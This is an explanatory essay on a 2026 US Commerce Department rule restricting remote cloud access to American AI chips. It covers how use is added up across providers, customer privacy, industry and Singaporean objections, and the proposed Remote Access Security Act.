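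Splitting computing among five providers works better for some purposes than for others. In a large training run, the chips have to exchange results every few seconds, so five distant sites are a poor substitute for one big cluster, though researchers are finding ways to train with less communication. Running finished models or doing many small experiments requires little contact between sites, so five providers would serve nearly as well as one. To add up the customer's total use, somebody would have to collect records from all five. The 2024 proposal would have let the US government begin doing this for American providers.

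Customers have good reasons to object to closer inspection. A hospital stores patients' records on rented servers, and a drug company's training data may be its most valuable asset. Nvidia's H100 has a mode that hides data on the chip from the data centre's staff. A provider that offers this mode to everyone is probably not self-blinding in BIS's sense, since most customers want it for honest reasons. A provider that stopped asking about parent companies just after the rule came out would find it much harder to defend itself.

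Names, owners and quantities are less sensitive, and banks already ask business customers for most of them. I think a provider can reasonably collect this information without reading anyone's data. Deciding who else can see it is harder. A Brazilian company may be willing to tell its cloud provider who its shareholders are but unwilling to have the list sent to the US government.

### Arguments about the rule

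The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that its rule brings controls on remote access closer to those on physical shipments. ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's official term for AI.) John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), welcomed the rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) as a step towards closing loopholes that China had used for years.

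Consistency is a strong argument for controlling rented computing as well as owned chips. If the United States has a good reason to stop a Beijing company from owning 1,000 H100s in Malaysia, that reason still applies when the company rents them. BIS is worried about what companies can do with the computing power, such as developing weapons or carrying out cyber-espionage, and a renter can do the same calculations as an owner. BIS had already accepted this in January 2026, when it included checks against "unauthorized remote access" in its conditions for H200 sales to China, published in the Federal Register (2026).

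The best reply is that renting leaves Washington with more control. Washington can't recover a chip once it is in Shenzhen, but a provider in Malaysia can cut off a tenant the same afternoon, and its records show how much the tenant used. Chinese companies that rent American chips also have less reason to buy Huawei's. But a provider can't take back a model once the tenant has downloaded it, and the engineers with the suitcases had travelled to Malaysia to get one. The reply is therefore stronger for customers that need rented chips every day to run a service than for those that need them for only one training run.

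Industry has more practical complaints. Morrison Foerster singles out the threshold and the method of adding up sites as key issues for companies to raise with BIS. The firm also thinks some of BIS's statements about whether earlier rentals were legal are open to challenge. A data centre that signed a five-year contract with a Chinese customer in 2024 could point to BIS's own opinions of 2009 and 2014. It now has 90 days to get a licence. That may not be enough if the operator first needs several weeks to trace its customers' owners and BIS then takes 60 to 90 days, which exporters called usual in 2004.

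Companies also had no chance to comment before the rule took effect. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that BIS relied on a 2018 law that lets it skip this step. There was a case for speed, because advance notice would have given Chinese companies and their suppliers several months to rush chips into the region. But with comments, BIS might have learned earlier whether "an entity" means one customer or all of them. It is also unclear how much of the rule BIS wrote. BIS says the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it, and a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted by Stan, had never seen that happen with a BIS rule.

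Singapore's response has been polite but worried. The government told reporters that Singapore is a trusted business hub and does not condone companies using their links with it to get around other countries' laws (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*). Xinhua's *Singapore studies impact of new U.S. chip export controls* (2026) reports that two ministries were consulting the affected companies and discussing the scope of the controls with US officials. Josephine Teo, the digital development minister, said Singapore would work to keep "trusted access" for legitimate businesses.

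Singapore's home affairs ministry has also complained that the US Justice Department and the FBI had done little to help its investigations despite repeated requests, especially in a case involving Supermicro (Ng, 2026, *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses*). Given this, Singaporean officials might understandably resent Washington calling their country a diversion risk. BIS has also threatened countries that "tolerate evasion" with import restrictions and a lower status under its export rules.

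Garekar (2026) writes in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* that the rule could end Southeast Asia's data centre boom. The damage will probably be uneven. Amazon or Microsoft can keep bringing chips into Johor without a licence, as long as their suppliers report the shipments and the data centres don't rent too much computing power to Chinese companies. A Malaysian competitor needs a licence for the same chips, even to serve the same customers. BIS can defend the difference because it can more easily take action against an American parent company if something goes wrong, but a Malaysian minister could fairly call it an advantage for American companies. The size of that advantage depends mostly on how fast BIS issues licences to honest local firms.

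It is too early to say whether the rule works. In early December 2026, it had been in force for less than three weeks, and the deadline for existing data centres was more than two months away. Even a drop in Chinese rentals in Malaysia would not prove that it works, since the tenants could have moved to smaller sites, other countries or companies that hide their owners.

### The Remote Access Security Act

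Congress has been considering a more direct approach, the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend US export controls to remote access itself. Representative Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the bill in 2025 and told Congress that the existing physical controls let China use American technology through the cloud. An earlier version passed the House in 2024 but got no further. ABC News reported in November 2026 that the current bill had also passed the House, but it had not become law by then.

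Such a law would let BIS require a licence for access itself, instead of having to regulate rentals through the delivery or transfer of a chip. BIS could then reach the data centre in Virginia as well as the one in Johor, and it would have a firmer answer to companies that cite the 2009 opinion. The law would not help a provider find out who really owns a customer or what a model is for, and BIS would still have to decide how much computing power a Chinese company may rent without a licence.
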